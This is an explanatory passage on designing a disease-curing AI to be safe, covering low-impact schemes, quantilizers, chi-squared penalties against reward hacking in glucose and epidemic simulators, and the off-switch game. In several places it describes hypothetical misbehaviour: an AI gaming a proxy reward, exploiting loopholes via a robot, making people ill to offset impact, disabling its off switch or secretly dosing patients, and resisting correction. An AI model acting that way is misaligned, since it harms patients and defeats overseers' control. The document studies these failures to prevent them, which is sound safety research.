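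Some successes are hard to recognise without a comparison. For an AI that picks research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding its choice alongside a random project from the same list, and rewarding the AI for how much better its choice turns out. A laboratory could likewise test a compound the AI chose against one picked at random.

### Splitting the answer between two AIs

One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals divides the answer between two AIs, so that neither half has much impact without the other. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a correctly aimed laser can deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because saving the planet is a large impact. So the designers ask one AI, Alice, for the horizontal coordinate and another, Bob, for the vertical one. Alice is designed to consider only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses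 whatever she does, so giving the right coordinate has almost no impact, and she gives it. Bob is designed to consider only worlds in which Alice is off, so he gives the right coordinate too, and the laser hits the asteroid.

For the list of compounds, asking each AI for half of the answer wouldn't work as well, because half of the binary digits would narrow 1,024 compounds to 32, which is already a large step towards a cure. The designers could instead hide the answer by adding another number to it. Suppose compound 412 out of 1,000 is the cure, and both AIs can solve an unrelated puzzle that is too hard for people, whose answer is 735. Alice reports the last three digits of 412 + 735, which are 147. Bob reports 735. Each number is useless alone, but subtracting 735 from 147, and adding 1,000 because the result is negative, gives 412.

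The penalty still covers everything except these two numbers, but it measures impact in a hypothetical world where the other AI is off. Readers of Armstrong's original post, *High impact from low impact*, raised several objections. One pointed out that Alice must give some probability to people getting the other coordinate in another way, in which case her own answer could have a large impact. Another noticed that an AI that expects the asteroid to hit will ignore any harm due after that date. For example, it could run a Ponzi scheme to buy computers if its victims wouldn't ask for their money until then. A medical AI that assumes the cure will fail may also assume that the patients will soon be dead. It would then ignore the harm from a drug that destroys their livers in ten years.

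Armstrong himself found what he called a critical flaw. In *High impact from low impact continued*, he imagined an AI that builds a robot to give the right coordinate if the other AI is off and to do something else if it is on. The robot is harmless in the only case the first AI takes into account, and that case never occurs. He suggested also requiring that even a superintelligent observer couldn't work out from the first AI's output that the other AI's state mattered to it. He thought the idea had potential but still had holes.

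The two AIs also have to stay ignorant of each other. Armstrong and Levinstein say that if they were robots that could meet, each would have to explain away the evidence that the other was on, and their behaviour would be unpredictable. Each AI could instead learn a general concept of low impact while the other is off, then apply it when both are on. But it might learn an artificial concept such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on", which also describes a low impact while the other is off. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule out such concepts.

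Even a single coordinate may be unsafe. Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), observed that a safe program could calculate the coordinate if it had a complete mathematical model of the laser and asteroid. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" coordinate might achieve the goal through a mechanism nobody intended. An AI told to cure a disease would have to work out the biology for itself, because nobody has a complete model of the human body.

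### Curing a simulated patient

Armstrong's *AI, cure this fake person’s fake cancer!* supposes that such a model exists and drops the penalty. The designers simulate a sealed room that contains a person with advanced cancer, enough food and air for a month, surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals. The AI's goal concerns only what happens in this simulated room, so it has no reason to take over real laboratories or trick real people.

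Armstrong expects the AI to begin by exploiting some gap in the definition of "alive and not having cancer" and killing the simulated patient. The designers then tighten the definition and run the simulation again. After a few rounds they should have a treatment that meets their requirements, and they can study how it works. They can also require one treatment to work on simulated patients with different cancers. In the simulation, unlike in a real hospital, they can see every mistake and start again.

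The treatment still has to work on real patients. Armstrong says the method needs an almost perfect model of a person, at least as detailed as a simulation of the whole brain, and he calls using a poorer one an unsolved problem. A poorer model is dangerous because the AI searches for whatever succeeds in the simulation, including treatments that succeed only because the simulation is wrong. Suppose one molecule in ten million is a real cure, and the model wrongly passes one in 100,000 of the ineffective ones. A search through all ten million would find one real cure and about 100 false ones. Clinical trials could identify the real cure, at some risk to participants.

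Even a perfect model of one patient in a sealed room wouldn't show whether a virus that kills tumours is contagious, because there is nobody else to infect. The designers could simulate a city, but Armstrong warns that the more the simulation resembles the real world, the more likely the AI is to invent something that is dangerous in reality too. He also rejects using the simulation to check that an AI behaves well before giving it real power, because the simulation differs too much from the real world. He doesn't consider it safe to repeat the process too often either, because the designers would in effect be searching for whatever wins their approval.

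Armstrong's readers disagreed about whether the AI would ignore the outside world. One argued that since people outside keep giving the patients cancer, the surest cure is to take control of those people. Armstrong replied that the designers should define the goal entirely within the model and reset the AI after each run. Another reader compared the AI to a maze-solving program, which receives a fixed description of a world and looks for the best sequence of actions in it, without forming beliefs about anything else.

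This defence limits what the AI can learn. A critic in the same discussion objected that an AI that can't correct its model isn't a very good AI and couldn't invent a new tool. Others answered that the known laws of physics leave plenty of room for new drugs. One suggested pausing the simulation whenever it reached something science couldn't predict, doing the experiment in a real laboratory and feeding the result back. That would make the model more accurate, but the AI's choices in the simulation would then determine what happens in the laboratory, so the simulation would no longer be completely separate from the real world.

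The first comment objected that if the simulated patient is detailed enough to be conscious, the designers have built a torture chamber. Armstrong admitted he hadn't considered this moral problem, but answered that some people might volunteer to be simulated if it led to a cure for cancer. Making the model crude enough to feel nothing would avoid the problem, but would also make it less likely to produce a treatment that works.

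### A list of permitted consequences

Another option is to let the AI act in the real world and tell it which results of the cure are acceptable. *Low impact*, Yudkowsky's article on Arbital, a website explaining AI alignment, gives some examples. People will notice they are well, hospitals will earn less and the population will rise. The AI should be free to cause these effects but keep its other effects as small as possible.

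Yudkowsky first considers exempting everything that follows from the completed task from the penalty. If an AI has to paint all cars pink, it then isn't penalised when people notice the new colour. But it also isn't penalised if the paint consists of microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are painted. A cancer cure that replicated and consumed all life on Earth would be exempt too, because the destruction would follow from the cure.

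People can easily tell the two kinds of consequence apart because they like one and not the other. But an impact measure is meant to work without a definition of good and bad, so Yudkowsky looks for a neutral distinction. Most ways of curing cancer lead people to notice that they are well, while few lead to a substance that spreads across the planet. Perhaps the AI could allow the usual consequences of a cure and count only the unusual ones as impact.

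He also doubts that this works. If an AI has to shut down a nuclear plant, people want it to release as little radioactivity as possible, even if a typical shutdown releases more. Most existing cancer drugs make patients ill, so an AI that could cause the usual amount of sickness without penalty would have no reason to find a gentler drug. A rule that penalised every departure from the usual might even discourage it from using one.

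The designers may not need a general rule, though. Yudkowsky suggests that a single task might have only a limited number of good consequences, which people could list. An incomplete list of permissions is also safer than an incomplete list of prohibitions. If the designers forget a permission, the AI treats a harmless result as impact, which usually only makes it less useful. The penalty would still apply to a replicating cure, even if nobody had thought of one.

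Forgetting a permission can still be dangerous because of offsetting. If the list includes survival but not the fall in hospital income, the AI has a reason to make other people ill to keep the beds full. The wording of a permission also matters, because "the population may rise" could cover births unrelated to the cure, which "cured patients may survive" would exclude. Yudkowsky notes that the AI could also influence its programmers to permit more consequences or to choose tasks with less impact.

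Even with a perfect list, the AI is still told to keep everything else as it would have been, and it could take this much too far. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI cures cancer and then spreads across galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies in its expected state. His later post *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* still includes low impact and the ability to shut the AI down among its principles for an AI that carries out a single bounded task.

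An AI could also learn the list from people. In the discussion under *Low impact* on the forum LessWrong, a critic proposed training it to predict which changes people would call problematic. The critic argued that such an AI would need no separate impact measure, because if 1% of big changes matter, an AI that recognises big changes can at least give each one a 1% chance of being a problem. Yudkowsky replied that a learned predictor might fail on a strange plan unlike its training examples, much as an image classifier can mislabel a pattern of static.

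He also worried that the AI would flag too much. In his example, ten people can each do four detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 checks in all, so a catastrophe that the AI ranks as the thousandth most worrying change goes unchecked. The critic's approach looks more practical now than it did then, because language models have learned much about what people object to without anyone writing a formula for it. But Yudkowsky's worry about unfamiliar plans remains, and a new cure may well involve an unfamiliar plan.

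### Plans that people can abort

The designers could also require that people be able to cancel the cure halfway. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if carrying out part of it and then aborting it has a minimal impact overall. In the notation used for penalties, if sₜ is the state of the world after t steps of the plan, the requirement is

d(abort(sₜ), s′) is small at every step t

where abort(sₜ) is the state after the abort procedure has run and s′ is the baseline. This is more than an off switch for the AI. If the AI has already released machines that copy themselves, switching it off does nothing to them. An abortable plan gives every machine, including the copies, a way to destroy itself on command.

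A medical AI might design a virus that kills tumour cells but can reproduce only while the patient takes a certain pill, so stopping the pill gets rid of the virus. An abort can also include further actions, so a surgical AI would plan to close the wound before it stopped. The requirement would make the AI prefer a drug that leaves the body within hours to a permanent change in the patient's genes, even if both worked equally well.

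Abort procedures can fail, particularly with living things. If one in a billion copies of the virus can reproduce without the pill, and a patient's body produces a hundred billion copies, about 100 of them will survive the abort. People also have to notice the problem in time, and no abort can help a patient who has already died or one who develops liver cancer ten years after the treatment ended.

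The requirement also needs an exemption. Suppose people stop the plan after the AI has cured half of the patients. If impact is measured against a world in which the AI did nothing, the abort with the least impact would make those patients ill again. The designers have to add that cured patients stay cured, which means they are again listing a permitted consequence.

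## Keeping the AI close to a trusted way of working

Designers who penalise impact have to exempt the cure, because it changes the world so much. They could instead penalise the AI for departing from a trusted policy, such as the way doctors treat patients now. An AI that saved a life in the usual way would then incur no penalty, however large its impact. Russell's machine, which gives people tumours so that it can run more trials, would incur an enormous penalty, because no doctor works like that. But the penalty would also apply to curing the disease, because no doctor can do that now.

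### Choosing from the best of ordinary practice

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple version called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers describe the trusted policy as a set of plans, each with a probability, such as how likely a competent doctor is to choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1, it imitates the doctor. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary optimiser, except that it still can't choose a plan the doctor would never choose.

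If P(a) is the probability of plan a under the trusted policy and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it multiplies each plan's probability by 1/q to make them add up to 1. If a doctor would choose a plan once in 1,000 times and it is among the best 1%, the quantilizer chooses it once in ten times. Any result of the plans, good or bad, therefore becomes at most 1/q times as likely. The table gives the highest probability that a harm and a cure can reach.

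| q | Harm that has a 1 in 10,000 chance under the trusted policy | Cure that has a 1 in a billion chance under the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.0001 | no limit | 1 in 100,000 |

To give this cure an even chance, the designers would have to set q at 2 in a billion or lower. The quantilizer would then put no limit on any harm that doctors cause more often than that. A cleverer method wouldn't avoid this trade-off. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains that Taylor proved quantilizing earns the highest expected reward if no plan may become more than 1/q times as likely.

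The limit covers harms that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weaken as the AI gets better at finding high-scoring plans. In MIRI's example, an AI could lower the cancer rate by making another terminal illness more common. Doctors would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer would hardly ever do it either, even if its faulty objective ranked the plan highest. A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a full optimiser to do the work if the trusted policy is unlikely to. Critics often object that an AI that only has to do well enough could do this.

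A quantilizer gives much weaker protection against harms that are already common. Suppose 2% of ordinary treatment plans cause lasting nerve damage, and these plans shrink tumours fastest. If the reward measures only tumour size, the top-scoring 1% of plans may all cause nerve damage.

Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If an AI quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, each decision can become ten times as likely, so a whole sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The designers can avoid this by applying q once to the complete course of treatment, but then they need to know how likely a doctor is to choose each one.

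A laboratory could get a similar limit without calculating any probabilities. It could have a model that imitates doctors propose 100 plans and then take the one with the highest score. No plan can become more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model proposed only one, because it has to be among the 100 proposals.

### When a more capable agent does worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when an agent optimises a slightly wrong medical goal with no such limit. They trained agents on a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what the designers want, and scored them on a different, "true" objective.

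One of their simulators models a COVID-19 epidemic with population data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results and can raise, lower or maintain restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy counted public health and the economy, while the true objective also counted political damage. Agents with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier than agents with smaller ones. They did well on the proxy because they kept intensive care use and average restrictions low. But the early restrictions were politically damaging because the public could not yet see a reason for them, so the true score fell sharply.

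In another simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it chooses a dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. It was trained to reduce a proxy, a standard measure of health risk, while the true objective was to reduce the cost to a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so about 4,200 extra units cost as much as one visit. Agents with larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low glucose but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

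Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies, including some for traffic and a video game. Five of them led to a lower true score, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as its neural network grew. Designers who tested only a smaller network would have had no warning. In most cases the proxy and the true objective were positively correlated, so a proxy can look reasonable and still fail once an agent optimises it hard enough.

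They then tried to detect the bad agents by comparing them with a trusted policy, a smaller network that behaved acceptably. Their detectors measured how differently the two would act in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. On the epidemic task, two detectors that averaged the difference over a run scored 45% and 60%. A third, which measured how much the difference varied during the run, scored 88% on that task but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. The epidemic test included only 13 agents, six of them bad, so even the 88% is weak evidence.

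### Comparing situations as well as actions

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why comparing the AI's actions with the trusted policy's often isn't enough. If an AI gives slightly less insulin than usual every five minutes, each dose is almost normal, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares how often the AI and the trusted policy get into each situation, as well as what they do there.

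Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that the AI spends in situation s taking action a, and let μ₀(s, a) be the same share for the trusted policy. Early steps count for slightly more than later ones. The distance between the two is

χ² = average of (μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) − 1)

where the average is over the situations and actions of the AI. The AI then maximises

proxy reward − λ · √χ²

If the AI behaves exactly like the trusted policy, χ² is 0. If it keeps to a fifth of the trusted policy's usual situations and actions, and each occurs five times as often, χ² is 5 − 1 = 4. If it keeps to a tenth, and each occurs ten times as often, χ² is 10 − 1 = 9.

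This penalty comes with a guarantee, which depends on how well the proxy and the true objective agree while the trusted policy is in charge. Let r be the correlation between them under that policy. If all gains are measured relative to the trusted policy and in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the AI improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With a χ² of 9, the lower bound falls to about −0.4, so the AI may have made patients worse off. The further the AI departs from ordinary practice, the more the proxy has to improve before anyone can be sure that patients benefit.

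The formula also suggests a penalty strength. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy, λ should be

λ = σ · √(1 − r²)

The penalty should be stronger for a worse proxy, and a perfect proxy needs none. Setting the penalty from r is more helpful than lowering λ until the AI does something, because the designers can estimate r without letting the AI treat anyone. They could ask doctors to judge a sample of ordinary treatments and compare their answers with the proxy. But if one treatment in 100,000 causes a fatal reaction, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not include one, and the estimate of r may be too high.

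### Results on simulated patients and epidemics

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the same kinds of simulator. In their glucose task, the two objectives roughly swapped roles, so the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin and the true objective was the patient's health. The trusted policy was a network trained to imitate an existing insulin pump controller. In the epidemic task, the proxy again left out political cost, and the trusted policy imitated a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones.

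The table gives the median true score over five training runs, with the best λ for each kind of penalty. Scores closer to zero are better, and the glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Glucose | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy alone | −73 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599 | −29.57 |
| χ² penalty on actions only | −75 | −12.29 |
| χ² penalty on situations only | −55 | −10.68 |
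| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −48 | −11.17 |
| True objective, for comparison | −43 | −2.65 |

The simulated patient did far worse under an agent trained without a penalty than under the ordinary controller. Penalising unusual actions prevented this but did not improve on the controller. Penalising unusual situations as well as actions gave the patient more than four-fifths of the benefit achieved by an agent trained on the true objective.

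In the epidemic, the best χ² penalty achieved only about a sixth of the possible benefit. The agent with the true objective found a much better strategy, which an agent kept close to the imitated strategies didn't reach. This is the most important result for curing a disease, because it suggests that keeping an AI close to ordinary practice works well when that practice is already nearly right, but gives up most of the benefit when it isn't.

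The results also depended on λ. These are the glucose scores for the χ² penalties at each strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

| λ | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −581 | −164 |
| 0.001 | −94 | −127 |
| 0.0025 | −97 | −93 |
| 0.005 | −77 | −55 |
| 0.01 | −85 | −48 |
| 0.025 | −86 | −51 |
| 0.05 | −75 | −113 |

The penalty on situations and actions beat the trusted policy's −73 only for λ between 0.005 and 0.025. A very strong penalty should bring the agent back to the trusted policy, so the poor score at 0.05 probably comes from imperfect training. χ² can't be calculated exactly in these simulators, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the trusted policy's. In the epidemic, the penalty on situations alone was less sensitive to its strength, and all but the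 weakest of seven strengths beat the trusted policy.

As in the gridworld tests, the experimenters chose the best λ using a score that real designers wouldn't have. The formula for λ narrows the search, but in the glucose task it allows any value up to 0.05, including several that left the patient worse off than the ordinary controller did.

Developers already use a related penalty when they train chatbots on human feedback. It keeps the probabilities of the chatbot's answers close to those of an earlier version, usually using a distance called KL divergence. Another distance, χ² divergence, penalizes very unusual answers more heavily. In a test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a small model scored the answers during training, and a larger model's scores were treated as the true measure of quality. On that measure, the earlier version scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to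 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the χ² penalty to 16.94. Whether the penalty compares actions or situations makes no difference when a chatbot gives a single answer, but it can matter a lot for an agent that uses tools over many steps, since small departures can add up as they do with insulin.

### Doses for patients with sepsis

Researchers have also trained AIs on the records of real patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes work by Raghu and colleagues on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, their AI chose among five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for a total of 25 combinations. It earned a positive reward if the patient survived.

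Raghu and colleagues couldn't try the AI's advice on patients, so they compared the doses it recommended with the ones doctors had given. Estimated mortality was lowest where the two agreed. The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* reports that Su and colleagues found the same pattern with an AI that recommended only fluids. It adds that the algorithm's clinical usefulness is still limited because nobody has tested it in prospective studies.

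This pattern doesn't prove that the AI's doses save lives, because it could also arise if doctors reserve unusual doses for patients who are already dying. Deaths would then be most common far from the usual dose, and an AI that had learned only to recommend the usual dose would show the same pattern. The records are also least informative where the AI's dose differs from the doctors' choice, because few patients received the dose it recommends. Staying close to what doctors do therefore makes the AI's advice easier to check but leaves less room for improvement.

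The trusted policy for treating sepsis is itself uncertain. Experts still disagree about the best treatment after decades of research, according to Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*. They add models of the heart and circulation to the learning method so that the AI doesn't have to rely only on what doctors did.

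A simpler way to keep the AI's behaviour familiar is to penalise abrupt changes of dose:

total reward = task reward − λ · (doseₜ − doseₜ₋₁)²

Raising a dose by ten units at once incurs a penalty of 100λ, while raising it by one unit ten times incurs a total of 10λ. The penalty therefore discourages jumps that would alarm a nurse, but the AI can still reach a dangerous dose in small steps, as it could with insulin. The penalty would also slow the AI's response when a patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses and a large change is the right treatment.

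### Molecules that only score well

Drug-design programs have a similar problem. They usually score new molecules with models that predict their properties from data on known molecules. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* explains that a faulty score does limited damage if chemists use it only to rank finished molecules. The risk grows when a program searches for the highest-scoring molecules, because it may find ones whose predicted properties are wrong.

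*In Search of Beautiful Molecules* gives an example involving docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A program can raise the score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, but the molecule then becomes harder to make and passes less easily through cell membranes. The resulting drug candidate is useless despite its excellent score, though it isn't especially dangerous.

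*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep a molecule-design program within the range where its predictions are reliable. The researchers tested it on drugs that block EGFR, a protein that many cancer drugs target. Three models predicted how strongly a molecule blocks the protein, how long the body takes to break it down, and how well it crosses membranes.

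For each model, they compare a new molecule with the known molecules in the training data. The similarity of two molecules is the number of structural features they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two molecules have 40 different features between them and share 26, their similarity is 26/40, or 0.65. The reward is

a weighted average of the three predicted properties if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every model i, and 0 otherwise

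where sᵢ is the molecule's highest similarity to anything in model i's training data and ρᵢ is the required level. The average is a geometric one, so a molecule can't make up for a complete failure on one property with high scores on the others. This is a limit rather than a penalty, so a molecule outside any model's range earns nothing, however good its predictions look.

If the required levels are too high, there may be no molecule that satisfies all three, and if they are too low, the predictions become unreliable. The method therefore tries different combinations of levels to find one that gives both high reliability and good molecules. In the main test it selected 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for crossing membranes.

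Without these limits, the program designed molecules that had excellent predicted properties but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. With them, its molecules contained a structure typical of such drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues also removed the approved EGFR drugs from the training data, and the program still designed one of them, gefitinib. This is good evidence that staying within a reliable range still allows useful discoveries, although the remaining data included molecules that closely resemble gefitinib. The evaluation relied on predictions and known drugs, not laboratory tests of the new molecules.

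A small change to a molecule can also make a drug much stronger or weaker, and a similarity rule can miss this. When Yoshizawa and colleagues increased the number of properties from three to 13, most of the reliability levels they could achieve were low. This is a serious limitation because a real drug has to meet many requirements at once.

### How much a simulator can show

The experiments on simulated patients and epidemics are more relevant to medicine than the gridworlds used to test impact penalties. The glucose simulator extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and its agents make a decision that real insulin pumps make. The experiments show convincingly that optimising a plausible medical proxy can do serious harm and that staying close to a trusted policy can prevent it.

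These experiments are less informative about harms that nobody expects. The agent in the glucose simulator can only change the dose of insulin, so it can't mislead the patient or take insulin from someone else. The experimenters also have to choose the "true" objective, and the choice can be arbitrary. Pan and colleagues treated low cost as the true goal and health as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did nearly the opposite. Many doctors would prefer the early restrictions that lowered the true score in the epidemic simulation. The scores therefore show what happens when two objectives differ, but they don't establish which one people should want.

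*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses both simulators, again with a reference policy, but it tries to correct the proxy itself. The agents in these tests are small networks that each learned one task. A more capable agent might find behaviour that the network estimating χ² misclassifies as ordinary practice. Pan and colleagues raise the same concern about their detectors, which would have to withstand an agent optimising against them. The mathematical guarantee holds for an optimiser of any strength, but only if the distance is measured correctly.

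### Whether a new cure can be close to existing practice

If the trusted policy is current treatment, no doctor following it has ever given a new drug, so μ₀ is zero for that drug and χ² is infinite for any policy that uses it. A quantilizer wouldn't choose the drug at any value of q. An AI under this constraint could still find a better dose or combination of existing drugs, which might save many lives.

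The designers could instead use the way researchers look for drugs as the trusted policy. Laboratories routinely make new compounds, test them on cells and animals, and give the promising ones to volunteers. An AI could discover a new compound that cures the disease by following these familiar steps, without doing anything unusual. Forced experiments would still be extremely unlikely, because hardly any laboratory would carry them out.

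This greatly improves the odds. Suppose one compound in 100,000 from a trusted laboratory turns out to be a cure, and one in a million seriously injures volunteers in a way that earlier tests miss. With q = 0.001, each compound the AI picks can have up to a 1 in 100 chance of being a cure. If the AI reaches that limit and picks 500 compounds independently, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one cure. But the chance of serious injuries can also rise to 1 in 1,000 per compound, or about 39% for at least one of the 500. The constraint doesn't ensure that the AI raises the chance of a cure more than the chance of harm. That depends on whether its score ranks cures above dangerous compounds.

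How the designers describe a familiar step also matters. If they record the exact structure of every compound, each new one looks unfamiliar and the AI can't use it. If they record only "gave volunteers a compound that had passed animal tests", a harmless drug and a contagious virus that attacks tumours may look the same. They would have to include every feature that makes a compound risky, such as the ability to reproduce, and they may not know them all.

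Designers can also extend the trusted range gradually. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest adding new data so that their models can make reliable predictions about more kinds of molecule. An AI could propose compounds slightly outside the range, and chemists could test them and add the results to the data for the next round. Repeating this many times might lead to a cure too far from current practice to reach in one step. But someone has to check each result before adding it, and a harm that takes ten years to appear could become part of the trusted practice before anyone notices it.

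## When asking a human first makes an AI safer

An AI that stays close to trusted practice will eventually reach a step nobody has taken before, such as giving volunteers a new kind of drug. Measuring how far that step departs from past practice can't show whether it is acceptable, but a person may be able to judge it. An approval requirement lets the AI take certain actions only after a human agrees to them. How much it helps depends on how well the human judges each request and on whether the AI has a reason to ask honestly.

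### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI benefits from letting a human stop it. The game formalizes co-author Russell's idea that an AI unsure of what people want would ask permission.

The AI has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or tell a human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The AI wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what the plan is worth to her. Let v be that worth, with v = 0 if nothing happens. The three options are then worth

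acting: E[v]

stopping: 0

asking a human who always judges correctly: E[max(v, 0)]

The last line holds because she allows the plan only if v is positive, so every bad case turns into a 0. It follows that

E[max(v, 0)] ≥ max(E[v], 0)

Asking is therefore never worse than either of the other two options, and it is strictly better than both whenever the AI is unsure whether the plan is good or bad.

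Suppose a medical AI proposes a trial of a new drug and estimates a 60% chance that the trial is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Running the trial without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping is worth 0. Asking a perfect approver, who allows the trial only if it is worth +10, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Without an approver, the AI would drop the trial, so asking lets a good trial go ahead while still preventing a harmful one.

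This reasoning works only if the AI treats the human's answer as evidence about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast such an AI with one that treats the human as part of its surroundings, saying yes with a fixed probability p whether or not the plan is good. Asking is then worth p · E[v], which can't exceed the better of acting and stopping. This second AI would learn no more about its plan from a human switching it off than from a bolt of lightning doing the same.

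### Approvers who make mistakes

Real approvers sometimes allow bad plans and block good ones. Suppose an approver passes 85% of good plans and 25% of bad ones. Asking about the trial is then worth

0.6 × 0.85 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 3.1

This is about half of what a perfect approver would achieve, but better than acting or stopping. The result depends on the AI's beliefs and the size of the possible harm.

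| What the AI believes about the trial | Acting | Stopping | Asking a perfect approver | Asking the fallible approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −20 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −1,000 | −40.5 | 0 | 9.5 | −4.4 |

In the second row, the AI expects to do better by not asking. The approver would lower the expected value by 1.4 by wrongly blocking good trials and raise it by only about 0.8 by stopping bad ones. With a possible loss of 20, the AI expects to do better by asking this approver only if it estimates the chance of a good trial at between about 37% and 91%.

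A human veto can't make every plan safe enough to propose. In the third row, asking is much better than acting without asking, but dropping the trial is better still. This approver lets a quarter of bad plans through, so asking cuts the chance of catastrophe by only three quarters, which isn't enough when the loss is so large. Asking would be worthwhile only if the approver passed fewer than about 16% of bad plans.

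Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about v follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let y(v) be the chance that the human allows a plan worth v, and y′(v) the rate at which that chance rises with v. The advantage of asking over the better of acting and stopping is

Δ = σ² · E[y′(v)] − |μ| · P(C)

where C is the event that the human overrules the AI's own best guess. The first term is large if the AI is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to how good the plan is. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if people overruled it at random. Their example of a case where Δ should be negative is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car knows what it has to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

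They model human error with

y(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she allows a plan worth +10 about 88% of the time and a plan worth −20 about 2% of the time. She would practically never allow one worth −1,000. This assumption is too kind for medicine, because it makes people err mainly when little is at stake. A drug that causes cancer ten years later is a disaster, but an approver may find it no easier to spot than a drug that causes a rash.

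### An AI that is too sure of itself

The AI makes these calculations from its own beliefs, so if it decides for itself when to ask, it will not ask when it is confident but wrong. For example, if it is 95% sure that a trial is good when the evidence supports only 60%, it runs the trial without asking. Running the trial is really worth −2, whereas asking first would have been worth 3.1.

A rule that the AI must always ask about trials removes this choice. The rule loses about 0.7 per trial if the AI's 95% estimate is right and gains 5.1 if the true figure is 60%. It is therefore worth having if the AI is overconfident in this way in more than about 12% of the trials it proposes.

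The designers could instead make the AI less certain, but that has a drawback too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that receives an imprecise signal of what a customer wants, and found it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the quality of the signal. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to ask but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A drug-discovery AI has millions of compounds to choose from, so if it were unsure about everything, it would send its approvers a nearly random selection.

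The game also assumes that the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there are other sources, the AI might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide. A medical AI has another source, because it could learn a great deal about a drug by secretly giving it to a few patients.

Uncertainty doesn't help if the AI is uncertain only about details. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which programmers order an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The AI doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, so it studies the question. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself.

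### Which actions should need approval

If an AI takes 2,000 actions a day and its approvers can study only 20 requests properly, something has to select which 1% of its actions go to a human.

The designers could write a fixed list of actions that always need approval, such as giving a substance to a person or ordering a dangerous virus. A list is easy to check, and it applies however confident the AI is. But, like a list of prohibitions, it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

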